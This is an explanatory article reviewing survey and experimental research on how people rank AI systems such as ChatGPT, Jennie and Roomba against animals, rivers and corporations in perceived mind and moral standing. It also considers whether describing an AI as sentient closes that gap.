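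The river and the corporation also ranked above every AI system by a large gap. It's less clear how the corporation compares with the ant. Ladak and colleagues label the corporation's patiency "moderate" and the animals' "high to very high", which would put the ant higher. But Jennie ranked below the corporation by a large gap and below the ant by only a medium one, which would put the corporation higher.

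The survey included no pigs, cows or sheep, but chickens rank near the bottom of livestock, so the AI systems almost certainly rank below other farm animals too. The ant is a low point of comparison, because earlier research that Ladak and colleagues cite found that people give ants close to the least moral patiency of any animal.

### The order changes with the question

AI's place below the animals is specific to some of the ratings. The table shows the range for each.

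| Rating | Lowest entity | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Adult human | Lowest animal | AI systems level with or above that animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | rock, 4.01 | Jennie, 21.85 | Cicero, 39.42 | 93.72 | chicken | five |
| Experience | plate, 3.64 | Roomba, 4.86 | Jennie, 16.87 | 96.93 | ant | none |
| Moral agency | plate, 9.33 | Roomba, 23.20 | Tesla, 54.58 | 94.28 | crab | all 14 |
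| Moral patiency | rock, 11.74 | Roomba, 18.41 | Jennie, 35.92 | 95.39 | ant | none |

Here "level" means the difference was not statistically significant. Each entity received about 490 ratings, enough to detect fairly small differences, so the ratings of level entities were probably close, though not necessarily equal.

On agency, AgentGPT, Sophia, the Tesla, AlphaZero and Cicero all scored about the same as the chicken, and Cicero also scored about the same as the toddler. The chicken scored lower than the ant, which is surprising because its brain is far larger. The descriptions participants read may partly explain this. They were told that ants work together to build nests, transport food and defend their colony, which sounds like planning towards a goal, but they read nothing comparable about chickens. A different pair of sentences might have raised the chicken's score above Cicero's,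 so the tie between them deserves less weight than the gaps in moral patiency.

AI systems scored lowest on experience, which includes the capacity for pain and pleasure. ChatGPT scored about the same as a rock and a hard drive, and its score did not differ reliably from the 4.86 for Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Jennie scored 16.87, well above the other AI systems but far below the ant.

The pattern for moral agency is nearly the reverse. Participants rated Roomba level with the crab, AlphaZero with the chicken, ChatGPT with the cat and the Tesla with the chimpanzee. They rated Sophia, Replika and Wysa above every animal except the chimpanzee. They thus held a companion chatbot more responsible for harm than a chicken, but thought it much less wrong to harm the chatbot.

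Ladak and colleagues suggest that people were thinking about how much damage each system could do. A self-driving car can kill someone and a mental health chatbot can harm a vulnerable user, whereas AlphaZero just plays chess. One of the two questions was how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, and someone might give a high answer because a car crash is terrible, without believing that the car is to blame. Participants may also have been judging the company behind the system. Ladak and colleagues concluded from an additional analysis that this was unlikely to explain their results, but the questions don't distinguish between the system and the company.

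### Perceived feeling predicts moral standing

Jennie had the least agency of any AI system, the most experience and the most moral patiency. Cicero had the most agency, but even the three chatbots outranked it on patiency. Seeming clever apparently does less for a machine's moral standing than seeming able to feel. Ladak and colleagues tested this across all 14 systems with a regression, which estimates how moral patiency varies with each mind rating while holding the other constant:

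moral patiency = 17.17 + 0.20 × agency + 0.43 × experience

If someone rates an AI system at 30 on agency and 5 on experience, the equation predicts a patiency rating of about 25. Ten more points of experience would add 4.3 points to the predicted rating, slightly more than twice the 2.0 points that ten more points of agency would add.

The model gives each participant and each system a separate baseline, so people who drag every slider to the right don't create a false link between experience and patiency. The coefficients therefore largely reflect disagreement between participants about the same system. The more a participant thinks ChatGPT can feel, the more concern they tend to say it deserves.

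A second, exploratory model covered all 26 entities and allowed the effects to differ between AI and everything else. Adding up its coefficients gives two equations:

- AI systems: moral patiency = 14.79 + 0.25 × agency + 0.52 × experience
- Other entities: moral patiency = 32.50 + 0.13 × agency + 0.43 × experience

Agency and experience ratings both have a stronger link to patiency for AI systems than for other entities. Ten extra points of experience go with 5.2 more points of patiency for an AI system, compared with 4.3 for another entity. But AI starts from a much lower baseline. For an entity rated 30 for agency and 10 for experience, the equations predict a patiency score of about 27 if it is an AI system and 41 if it isn't. The second number is only a loose guide, because the other entities range from plates to people. Still, the difference suggests that AI's low standing isn't due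 only to how much mind people see in it.

The river ratings support the same conclusion. Participants gave the river less agency than any AI system and no more experience, yet far more moral patiency. People evidently have reasons to protect a river that don't depend on its having a mind and don't apply to machines.

The two mind ratings explain only 18% of the variation in patiency ratings among AI systems, compared with 48% in the model of all 26 entities. Jennie and Roomba, for example, are 17.5 points apart on patiency. Their 12-point difference on experience should produce a gap of only about 5 points by the first equation, and Jennie's lower agency should shrink it slightly. Something else must account for most of the gap, perhaps Jennie's resemblance to a puppy. Ladak and colleagues note that the four AI systems with the highest patiency (Jennie, Sophia, Spot and the Tesla) all have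 physical bodies, but so does Roomba, which came last. For the Tesla, participants may have been thinking about the cost of damaging someone's car.

None of this shows that seeing feelings in a machine causes people to care about it. Participants answered all eight questions about an entity on one page, so a general liking for it could have raised several answers at once. A puppy-like face might independently make a robot seem both more sentient and more worth protecting. Caring about a machine could also lead people to see a mind in it. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* cites research in which imagining people treating a robot kindly led participants to see more mind in it, and research in which people attributed a mind and a capacity for pain to digital avatars that had come to harm. Experiments that vary how an AI's mind is described are a better test of cause.

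Familiarity with AI also predicted patiency, even after Ladak and colleagues controlled for both mind ratings. Each extra point on the familiarity scale was associated with 1.84 more points of patiency. Using AI often may lead people to care about it slightly more, or people who like AI may use it more.

### Earlier ratings of robots beside frogs, dogs and chimpanzees

Well before chatbots became common, psychologists found that people credit machines with more agency than experience. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) analysed 2,399 online surveys in which people compared 13 characters two at a time. One was Kismet, a "sociable" robot that communicates through gaze, facial expressions, posture and babbling. The animals were a frog, a pet spaniel and a young chimpanzee, so the study did not include a farm animal.

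Kismet scored between the chimpanzee and a five-year-old girl on agency, which put it above all three animals. On experience, it scored about as low as a dead woman. *Mind Perception in HRI*, a paper on how people attribute mental states to robots, describes Kismet and God as tied for last place on experience.

Gray and colleagues also asked participants which of two characters they would find it more painful to harm if forced to harm one. Across the 13 characters, reluctance to harm correlated at 0.85 with experience and only 0.26 with agency. Judgments about who deserved more punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. For AI, however, Ladak and colleagues found that agency and experience predicted moral agency about equally well (coefficients of 0.28 and 0.26).

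Participants in two later studies that included animals thought robots feel very little, but the results for agency differed. Sentience Institute's *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities Appendix* summarizes a 2018 study by Akechi and colleagues of 33 autistic and 45 non-autistic participants. Both groups rated robots above dogs in agency but about the same as rocks in experience. Ladak and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Oliver Jacobs and colleagues in which participants rated eight real machines, including Alexa, Siri, Roomba and Sophia, and gave every one of them less agency than a frog.

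Machines ranked above a chimpanzee on agency in 2007, below a frog in 2022 and below an ant in 2025. The 2007 and 2025 studies measured agency differently, so these rankings don't show a steady loss of respect for machines. The 2007 measure combined seven capacities, including memory, communication and recognising emotions, and Kismet's description emphasised its social skills. The 2025 measure covered only planning and self-control, which may favour a foraging ant over a chatbot that waits for a question.

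The format also differed. Participants in 2007 chose between pairs, while those in 2025 moved sliders. Format can affect the size of a preference. Jacobs's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, describes an art experiment in which people favoured human-made work over AI-made work more strongly when they had to choose between the two than when they rated them on a numerical scale.

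### Which systems are missing?

Ladak and colleagues chose not to include near-duplicate systems, so ChatGPT represented all general-purpose chatbots. They left out Claude and Gemini, and the paper was published in April 2025, so it doesn't cover systems released later. Participants rated "ChatGPT" with no version specified, and read that it can hold text-based conversations and answer questions. AgentGPT was the only general-purpose agent on the list.

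More recent studies ask about newer systems but don't include animals. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault when generative AI causes harm, ended with four sliders about the systems participants use in their own lives, with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as examples. The pain and pleasure questions are almost identical to those of Ladak and colleagues. The answers could show whether people now see more feeling in chatbots, but not whether they see as much as in an ant, because the sliders cover only generative AI. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) studies AI companions and relies on the 2007 survey for its contrast between robots and animals. Pauketat's summary of the Sentience Institute's work in 2025 includes the 26-entity study but no repeat of it.

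Greater capability may not be enough to change the ranking. ChatGPT can do far more than Siri, yet participants' ratings of how much the two can feel did not differ reliably, and they gave ChatGPT only slightly more moral patiency. AlphaZero plays chess better than any human but still ranked below ChatGPT. If newer models differ from ChatGPT mainly in that they can do harder tasks, these comparisons give little reason to expect them to rank above an ant, let alone a chicken.

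Participants in the 2025 survey judged the systems from a photograph and two sentences, so direct contact with them might matter more. Ladak and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which people rated ChatGPT higher on agency and experience after seeing its responses to three short prompts. University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* describes a survey of 300 US adults by the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming, in which people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to attribute consciousness to it.

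That survey also suggests that ChatGPT's tie with a rock depends on asking about pain and pleasure. According to slides from the University of Waterloo, participants gave ChatGPT an average of 26 out of 100 for consciousness, and two thirds gave it at least some. Many people may therefore suspect that a chatbot has some consciousness but doubt that it can feel pain. Colombatto and Fleming give no score for a chicken or an ant, however, and an animal could score much higher on the same question.

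## Does AI pass animals when people are told it is sentient?

In the survey where people ranked ChatGPT below an ant, they also thought it could feel about as much as a rock. People may rank AI low only because they think it feels nothing. Researchers can test this by telling people that an AI is sentient and asking how much it matters. If this explanation is right, most of the gap between AI and animals should close.

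If people still rank AI below animals after being told it is sentient, that would suggest that something besides doubt about its sentience is also lowering its rank. This inference holds only if people believe what they are told about the AI, imagine its feelings to be about as strong as an animal's, and compare it with the kind of animal the researcher has in mind.

### The same statement about AIs, animals and the environment

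The AIMS survey comes closest to testing this on a representative sample. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) surveyed 1,232 US adults in November and December 2021 for *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*. They recruited participants through the polling company Ipsos and weighted the answers to match the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. They told participants that sentient robots/AIs are those that can have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering.

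Participants responded to two statements, each in three versions about AIs, animals and the environment. In the AI versions, the first statement was "Sentient robots/AIs deserve to be included in the moral circle", and the second was that the welfare of robots/AIs is among the most important social issues in the world today. The second leaves out the word "sentient", so only the first properly tests how people respond when told that an AI can feel.

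In 2021, 48.25% of people who gave an opinion agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be in the moral circle. Animals and the environment scored significantly higher on this statement and on the one about welfare. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) repeated the survey with 1,169 adults in April and May 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and again found that sentient AIs scored lower than animals and the environment.

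The last column of the table estimates the size of the gap from generalised eta squared, which here is the share of all the variation in answers associated with whether the statement was about AIs, animals or the environment. The estimate is the distance between AIs and the other two, assuming that animals and the environment scored about the same.

| Statement | Share of variation, 2021 | Share of variation, 2023 | Implied gap in standard deviations |
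|---|---|---|---|
| Deserve to be in the moral circle | 24% | 25% | about 1.2 in both years |
| Welfare is a leading social issue | 34% | 29% | about 1.5, then 1.4 |

A gap of 1.2 is very large by the standard Ladak and colleagues used, even though the AIs in the moral circle statement were sentient by definition. The estimate would hardly change if animals and the environment differed modestly from each other.

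Pauketat and colleagues counted "no opinion" answers as the midpoint of the seven-point scale when they calculated averages. On average, 17% of participants had no opinion on the group of statements that includes the one about sentient AIs and the moral circle, compared with 4% for the animal statements. This difference can't have created the gap of 1.2 standard deviations unless people's answers were unusually uniform, because the AI average would have risen by only about half a point even if all of that 17% had agreed as strongly as possible. The "no opinion" answers matter more for the 48% figure, which leaves them out. If 17% had no opinion on this statement, only about 40% of all participants agreed with it.

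The phrase "moral circle" may also have lowered support. Pauketat and colleagues didn't define it for participants, and support was much higher for several plainer statements.

| Statement about sentient AIs, 2021 | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| They deserve protection from people who enjoy inflicting pain on them | 82% |
| It is right to protect them from vindictive punishment | 76% |
| They deserve to be treated with respect | 75% |
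| Physically damaging them without their consent is wrong | 68% |
| Society should develop welfare standards for them | 59% |
| They deserve to be in the moral circle | 48% |
| They should have legal rights | 37% |

Taken literally, some of these answers conflict. If it is wrong to damage a being without its consent, that being would seem to be in the moral circle already. Some participants may have read "included in the moral circle" as "treated like one of us". Others may oppose cruelty because they think it shows bad character. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that words such as "torture" and "respect" may have prompted people to give socially approved answers. They had expected less support overall than they found.

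Participants did not judge the plainer statements for animals, so it is unknown whether AIs would score as far below animals on respect or protection from harm. Any confusion about the phrase "moral circle" should have affected all three versions of that statement, so the gap between AIs and animals is more trustworthy than the 48% figure.

### Has the gap changed since 2021?

Only nine of 93 comparisons between 2021 and 2023 showed a statistically significant change, even though ChatGPT arrived in between. People felt more threatened by AI, saw more mind in it, and thought sentient AI was likelier within a century. They also felt more moral concern for animal-like companion robots. But *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), an academic paper on the AIMS results, reports that agreement that sentient AIs deserve to be in the moral circle fell to 44.6%, a drop that was not statistically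 significant. The results show that people can come to see more mind in current AI without becoming more willing to include sentient AI in the moral circle.

The third wave surveyed 1,099 adults in November and December 2024. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) mainly compares this sample with one from Prolific, but it also reports an average across six statements about how people should treat AIs, including the moral circle one. That average was 3.98 on the seven-point scale, almost exactly neutral. Support for banning the development of sentient AI had grown from 58% in 2021 to 66%. Supporting a ban does not necessarily mean caring about sentient AI. In the 2021 data, caution about developing it was unrelated to moral consideration for it. The institute ran another wave in 2025.

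### How much does the word "sentient" add?

The matched statements show where sentient AIs rank, but not whether calling them sentient increased support for including them in the moral circle. The best evidence on that is a second 2023 survey, in which the Sentience Institute reused some AIMS statements without the word "sentient". *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* reports that 36.2% of participants in that survey agreed that AIs deserve to be in the moral circle. In the main 2023 survey, 44.6% agreed that sentient AIs do. Each survey had more than a thousand participants, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

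Adding the word "sentient" seems to have had a small effect compared with the gap between AI and animals. If answers roughly follow a bell curve, a gap of 1.2 standard deviations would put agreement about animals somewhere above 80%, and adding the word would have closed less than a fifth of the gap.

The comparison is flawed, though, because the surveys differed in framing as well as in the word "sentient". The main survey was framed around morality, and the second around risk and safety. Thinking about the dangers of AI may make people less generous towards it, in which case part of the 8-point difference comes from the framing and the effect of "sentient" is even smaller. An inexpensive experiment could isolate that effect by randomly assigning people to read the statement with or without the word and changing nothing else.

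### Does a copied animal get the concern an animal gets?

Participants in the AIMS survey also said how much moral concern they thought they should show for 11 types of AI:

- robots: human-like and animal-like companion robots, human-like retail robots, and machine-like cleaning and factory robots
- software: virtual avatars, complex language algorithms, video game characters and AI personal assistants
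- copies: exact digital copies of human brains and of animals

This question didn't describe any of the entities as sentient, though being an exact copy of a human brain suggests sentience. In 2021, copies of human brains averaged 3.33 and video game characters averaged 2.46, with higher numbers meaning more concern.

Exact digital copies of animals received surprisingly little moral concern. In 2023, Pauketat and colleagues compared every pair of types and found no reliable difference in concern between these copies and animal-like companion robots, human-like retail robots or AI personal assistants. Copies of human brains did differ reliably from copies of animals.

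Participants apparently judged the copied animal more as technology than as an animal. This reading fits another set of answers, in which participants chose pairs of circles to show how connected each type of AI is to humans. In 2021, Pauketat and colleagues found that personal assistants such as Alexa, which millions of people talk to, averaged 3.74 on this measure, while copies of animals, which nobody has met, averaged 3.08. Types of AI that seemed more connected to humans also tended to get more concern.

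Participants didn't rate a living animal on this scale, so we can't tell exactly how much lower they would rate a copy than the original. In the experiment Hossenfelder describes, people preferred one living pig to 1,000 digital pigs, which suggests that the difference is large, though having to choose may have exaggerated it. It's also unclear which animal participants imagined being copied, since the wording could apply to a dog, a cow or a wasp.

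### Digital humans beside chimpanzees

An online experiment with 400 Americans, matched to the population on age, gender and politics, made the premise much more explicit. The researchers asked participants to imagine computer simulations of people, with bodies and brains, that work exactly like biological people. They told participants that both these digital humans and chimpanzees would have the same capacity for suffering and pleasure as typical humans.

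Participants then compared each being with a typical biological human on scales from 0 to 100. A score of 100 on the harm question meant that harming the being would be as bad as harming a typical human. Next, each participant had a four-round conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The model argued to one group that harming a chimpanzee is as wrong as harming a human, and to the other that harming a digital human is. Afterwards, participants saw their original answers and could change them.

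| Rating compared with a typical human | Chimpanzee, before | Chimpanzee, after | Digital human, before | Digital human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How bad it would be to harm one | 83.9 | 87.6 | 44.4 | 56.9 |
| Capacity to suffer | 87.3 | 90.0 | 53.7 | 63.7 |
| Intelligence | 57.2 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 80.3 |

The table shows that participants thought a digital human would be far more intelligent than a chimpanzee but far less able to suffer. They had just read that it would suffer exactly as a human does, yet on average they rated its capacity to suffer at little more than half a human's, so many evidently didn't accept the premise.

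The average of 44 for harm is also a poor guide to individual participants' views. The standard deviation was 36.1, compared with about 29 if answers had been spread evenly from 0 to 100, so answers must have clustered towards the two ends. Some participants thought harming a digital human would be nearly as bad as harming a person, while others thought it would hardly matter.

The researchers concluded that doubt about sentience was the main reason for the low concern for digital humans. Across chimpanzees and digital humans, each extra point of perceived capacity to suffer was associated with 0.65 more points on the harm question, and each extra point of perceived intelligence with 0.12 more. Before the conversation, chimpanzees scored 33.6 points higher than digital humans on capacity to suffer, which predicts a lead of about 22 points on harm. Digital humans were rated more intelligent,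 which reduces the predicted lead to about 19.5 points. The actual lead was 39.5 points, so the two ratings explain about half of it.

The other half does not prove prejudice against digital beings. Slider answers are noisy, and noise makes the link between two ratings look weaker than it is, so doubts about suffering may explain more than half. They may also explain less than half, if people who dislike the idea of digital humans rate them lower on suffering for that reason.

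The conversation raised concern for digital humans by 12.5 points and for chimpanzees by 3.7, though chimpanzees started near the top of the scale and had less room to rise. Digital humans still ended 27 points below where chimpanzees had started. Some of the change may also have come from participants giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, since a program had just argued for it over four rounds and they were then invited to revise their answers. The researchers planned to contact the same people about a month later to see whether the change lasted.

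The chimpanzee and the digital human are both poor choices for a comparison with livestock. People rank the chimpanzee far above the chicken, and the digital human is a copy of a person, not of a chicken or a chatbot. The digital human ranks well below the chimpanzee, the most human-like animal, but it might still rank above a chicken.

### What people would do to protect an AI that can feel

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* shifts the question from moral standing to policy. In May 2024, Noemi Dreksler and her co-researchers put the same questions to a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults and to 582 AI researchers who had published in leading venues. They asked about "subjective experience", meaning the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceiving things and feeling pleasure and pain.

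Both groups thought it unlikely that any AI had subjective experience at the time, but expected that to change.

| Median answer | US public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI had subjective experience in 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| Chance by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Chance that it never will | 25% | 10% |
| Confidence needed before giving an AI some moral consideration | 67% | 65% |

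Neither group required certainty that an AI had subjective experience before giving it some moral consideration. But the public's median threshold was 67% confidence, and its median estimate of the chance that AI had subjective experience in 2024 was 5%. Someone who held both median views would not have given the AI of 2024 moral consideration. Even the public's estimate for the end of the century is slightly below the threshold. Detection would be another obstacle, since both groups saw only a 60% chance of being able to tell whether an AI has subjective experience.

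For other questions, people had to suppose they were confident that an AI had subjective experience, a stronger assumption than in AIMS, whose wording only labels the AI sentient. More people agreed than disagreed that such an AI deserves respect, legal protection and the kind of care people give pets. Support was weakest for autonomy, for political rights such as voting, and for "computing rights" such as access to energy and updates, which 49% of the public and 35% of researchers favoured. Both groups were divided over whether to protect the AI's welfare for its own sake. They agreed much more strongly that it should have responsibilities, such as behaving honestly and answering for its actions.

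Support for protecting AIs with subjective experience was much lower than support for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses. Ladak and colleagues' participants likewise rated a corporation higher in moral patiency than any AI system. The two samples answered quite different questions, so the similar results are harder to attribute to wording. As in the AIMS survey, though, the comparison was with animals in general, not with livestock.

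Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, while 31% disagreed. Among researchers, 17% agreed and 59% disagreed.

### Why might the gap survive?

Some participants may not believe that an AI could be sentient. In the 2024 AIMS sample, 25% said that sentient AI is impossible and 40% weren't sure. The digital human ratings show that participants had the same doubt even after being told explicitly that digital humans were sentient, and an analysis of participants' messages to GPT-4o suggested that they mostly argued about whether the being could suffer.

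People who firmly believe AI can't be sentient probably don't account for the whole gap. Suppose a quarter of the people with an opinion in 2021 thought sentient AI was impossible, and all of them refused to include it for that reason. Agreement among everyone else would then have been about 64%, still well below the rough estimate for animals. But the remaining gap could shrink a great deal if people who were unsure whether AI could be sentient also answered with today's machines in mind. The published figures don't separate the answers of people who think sentient AI is possible from the rest, but the AIMS data are public, so other researchers could make that comparison.

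People may also accept that an AI is sentient but imagine that its feelings are weak. The AIMS definition mentions happiness and suffering but does not specify their intensity. The definition in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* is even looser, because an AI that only sees colours would qualify. Only the digital human study specified how strong the feelings were, and participants still rated those feelings lower. None of the three studies can rule out this explanation.

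The environment, like the river in Ladak and colleagues' survey, is a useful comparison because it has no feelings. It still scored far above AIs that were sentient by definition, so the AIs' lower score can't be explained by their feelings being weak. People may have been thinking of the animals that live in forests and rivers, or of how much humans depend on them. Whatever their reason for valuing the environment, being told that a machine can feel doesn't give them the same reason to value the machine.

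No AIMS item mentions a farm animal. The statements say only "animals", and a participant may well picture a dog. Pets rank far above farm animals, so if most participants were thinking of pets, the gap between sentient AIs and farm animals could be much smaller than the gap between sentient AIs and "animals".

The 48% of AIMS participants who would include sentient AIs can't be fairly compared with the 49% of people who ticked the chicken on Leite and colleagues' checklist. AIMS participants only had to agree with a statement, which is easier than ticking the animals one feels obliged to show concern for. A fair test would include the statement "chickens deserve to be included in the moral circle" alongside the one about sentient AIs in the same survey.

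## Do doubts about AI's mind explain its low place?

People rank AI below animals even after reading that it is sentient, but many of them don't believe what they read. Doubts about AI's mind could therefore still explain much of its low place.

This explanation is that people give a being moral concern in proportion to how much they think it can feel, and that they think AI can feel very little. The second claim is well supported, since none of the 14 AI systems in the 26-entity survey averaged more than 17 out of 100 for experience. The first is harder to establish.

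The idea that moral concern depends on perceived minds goes back to the 2007 survey by Gray, Gray and Wegner, in which people were most reluctant to harm the characters they thought could feel the most. Ladak, Harris and Anthis, in *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*, write that Kurt Gray and colleagues went further in 2012 and argued that mind perception is the "essence" of morality. In their view, people understand every moral wrong as an agent intentionally harming a patient who suffers. *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, a paper from Gray's laboratory, treats this as a matter of degree, so that an act seems more immoral the more it seems to involve an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable patient. Deleting a chatbot would then seem harmless because nobody appears to suffer.

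A related theory, moral typecasting, holds that people tend to see a being as either an agent or a patient, so the more it seems able to act, the less it seems able to be wronged. If so, people would give low moral standing to a machine that seems to plan well and feel nothing.

Together, these theories predict that describing an AI as able to feel will greatly raise concern for it, while describing it as clever or independent will have little effect or even lower concern. They also predict that beings that seem to feel equally little will receive equally little concern.

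### Would people sacrifice a robot that feels?

Sari Nijssen and colleagues published an early test in 2019, before chatbots became common. The NESS's *Caring About Robots* (2019) describes their two experiments, which adapted the trolley problem by asking people whether to sacrifice one individual to save a group. In the first, the individual was a human, a human-looking robot or a mechanical-looking robot, and participants read either a neutral story about that individual or one that gave it human attributes. Participants sacrificed robots more readily than humans, but they were less willing to sacrifice a robot if it looked human or if the story gave it human attributes.

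According to *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), a summary from Radboud University, the humanising description included thoughts, experiences, pain and emotions, so the first experiment can't show which of these mattered. The second experiment separated feelings from agency, and feelings had the larger effect, as the mind explanation predicts. However, the comparison was with humans, not animals.

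### Which features make an AI seem wrong to harm?

Conjoint experiments can compare many features at once. Market researchers use them to find out, for example, whether buyers care more about a phone's battery or its camera. They show people two products whose features vary at random and ask which one they would choose. Because each feature varies independently, researchers can estimate how much it changes people's choices on average.

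Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, applied this method to "artificial beings". They showed 1,163 US adults 13 pairs each and asked which being in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm. The descriptions drew on 11 features, but to keep the task manageable, each participant saw only seven, which stayed the same across all 13 pairs.

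| Feature | Comparison | Increase in chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | to a great extent, versus not at all | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | to a great extent, versus not at all | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | to a great extent, versus not at all | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | to a great extent, versus not at all | 17.6 |
| Body | human-like, versus none | 15.9 |
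| Tries to avoid damage | to a great extent, versus not at all | 12.2 |
| Uses human language | to a great extent, versus not at all | 11.3 |
| Autonomy | to a great extent, versus not at all | 10.6 |
| Complex program | to a great extent, versus not at all | 9.1 |
| Intelligence | to a great extent, versus somewhat | 8.4 |
| Purpose | companionship, versus three other purposes | 8.2 to 11.5 |

Expressing emotions had one of the two largest effects, which supports the mind explanation. But acting on moral judgments had about as large an effect, and in the 2007 survey morality was part of agency, along with recognising emotions. Autonomy, language and intelligence had smaller but positive effects. This counts against moral typecasting, because AIs that seemed more capable did not receive less moral concern.

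Avoiding damage had only about half the effect of expressing emotions, even though it might suggest that a being can feel pain. The wording may explain this, since a robot vacuum cleaner that backs away from the stairs avoids damage without seeming to feel anything. Acting out pain appears to be more persuasive. heise's *Study: Can humans feel compassion for robots?* describes experiments by Marieke Wieringa at Radboud University in which some participants had to shake a robot. When the robot made pitiful noises, they felt more pity and were no longer willing to shake it.

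*Features of Moral Consideration*, a longer report of the same conjoint experiment, compares the mind explanation with a "humanness" explanation, which holds that people care about a being to the extent that it resembles humans, including in looks and behaviour. Ladak and colleagues judged that the results for four features fitted both explanations, the results for five fitted only humanness, and the result for damage avoidance fitted neither. They left intelligence out of the comparison because it had only two levels.

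That score is less decisive than it looks. The humanness account could have explained a weak effect of moral judgment by treating moral judgment as a sign of refined thinking, or a strong effect by treating it as a sign of warmth towards others. The researchers noted that either reading was possible, then adopted the second.

The experiment also couldn't separate humanness from perceived feeling. Its descriptions covered only outward behaviour, because some people think AI can't have feelings. But a participant who read that an AI acts on moral judgments may have inferred that it feels compassion. The researchers didn't ask how much feeling participants saw in each AI, so any of the features could have had its effect partly by making the AI seem more sentient. This may be true even of the human-like body. Ladak and colleagues argue that the body's effect is probably separate, because the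 descriptions also included signs of a mind. But each participant saw only seven of the 11 features, so about 36% never saw whether the AIs expressed emotions, and they may have taken the body as a sign of feeling.

Participants had to pick one being from each pair even if they thought no artificial being could ever be wronged. Those who thought so chose much as everyone else did. The results therefore show how people rank AIs against each other, but not whether they would rank any AI above a chicken.

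### What happens when an AI's feelings are spelled out?

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* tests this more directly by telling participants whether an AI has feelings. Across four preregistered experiments, 2,702 US adults read about Corion, a fictional assistant that does calculations and searches for information. In the sentient version, Corion has moods and emotions, and takes intense pleasure in a cool breeze. In the non-sentient version, it feels nothing when the breeze arrives. All participants then read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

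Participants rated Corion's mind and answered questions about moral consideration, such as whether robots and AIs deserve respect and whether fairness applies to them. The table shows how much the sentient description raised each average, in standard deviations. The figures for experiments 3 and 4 were converted from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | Perceived sentience | Perceived mind overall | Moral treatment | Fairness |
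|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 0.24 (not significant) | 0.26 |
| 3 | 741 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 1,451 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The description had a very large effect on how much mind people saw but only a small effect on moral consideration. Disbelief doesn't explain the difference, because most participants evidently accepted the description, unlike many of those who read about digital humans. In experiment 2, the average rating of Corion's sentience rose from 6 to 69 out of 100.

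The small effect doesn't rule out the mind explanation, because participants rated the mind of Corion but answered moral questions about "robots/AIs" in general. Someone could think it cruel to make Corion work overtime without concluding that robots in general deserve respect, because most robots are nothing like Corion. The results show that one sentient AI does little to raise the standing of AI as a group, but they don't show how much people would care about the sentient AI itself.

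Describing Corion as autonomous also increased moral consideration. In experiment 1, which varied only autonomy, this description raised the moral treatment score by 0.44 standard deviations and the fairness score by 0.33. This result can still fit the idea that feelings matter most, because participants also rated the autonomous Corion as more sentient, by about 30 points out of 100, even though the description was about independence and not feelings. People apparently find it hard to imagine a being that sets its own goals but feels nothing.

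Experiments 3 and 4 varied both sentience and autonomy, which makes their effects easier to separate. Sentience affected moral treatment more than autonomy did in experiment 3 and about as much in experiment 4. In experiment 4, moral consideration was lowest when Corion had neither trait, but it was not reliably higher with both traits than with one. This doesn't fit a simple rule in which concern rises by the same amount with each increase in perceived feeling.

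### Trees and rivers also rank above AI

People rank apple trees and rivers above AI. Yet Ladak and colleagues found that people thought Jennie, the robot puppy, was slightly more able to feel than a river. If doubts about AI's mind explained its low place, people would rank Jennie above a river.

Perceived feeling therefore can't be the only source of moral standing, but it might still explain most of the gap between AI and a chicken. In an invented example, people give a being up to 50 points of concern for seeming able to feel and 30 points for being part of the living world. The river gets only the 30 points for being part of the living world. The chicken gets those 30 plus 40 for seeming able to feel, and the AI gets no points. The river outranks the AI even though neither seems able to feel, but perceived feeling still accounts for 40 of the 70 points between the chicken and the AI.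 If people came to believe that the AI felt as much as a chicken, it would pass the river but remain 30 points behind the chicken.

Doubts about mind may therefore explain more or less of AI's low place, depending on what other quality gives trees and rivers their standing and whether chickens have it too. Being natural isn't enough, since a rock is as natural as a river but ranked below even Roomba for moral patiency.

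Ecological value more plausibly explains the river's score. The description that participants read mentioned fresh water and support for ecosystems, so those who called it very wrong to harm the river may have been thinking of the fish in it and the people who drink from it. In that case, part of the river's score reflects concern for beings with minds. Similar concern may help explain why the corporation, which is neither alive nor natural, outranked every AI system, since harming a company can harm its workers. This explanation fits an apple tree less well, because few beings depend on any one tree.

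Being alive might explain the apple tree's place. Doran's *Aesthetic Animism* describes a view among environmental philosophers that plants have interests of a sort, because things can go well or badly for them even if they don't care. Trees and chickens can thrive or sicken in a way that has no obvious equivalent for a chatbot. If ordinary people share this view, they give a chicken some moral weight for being alive that an AI wouldn't gain by becoming sentient.

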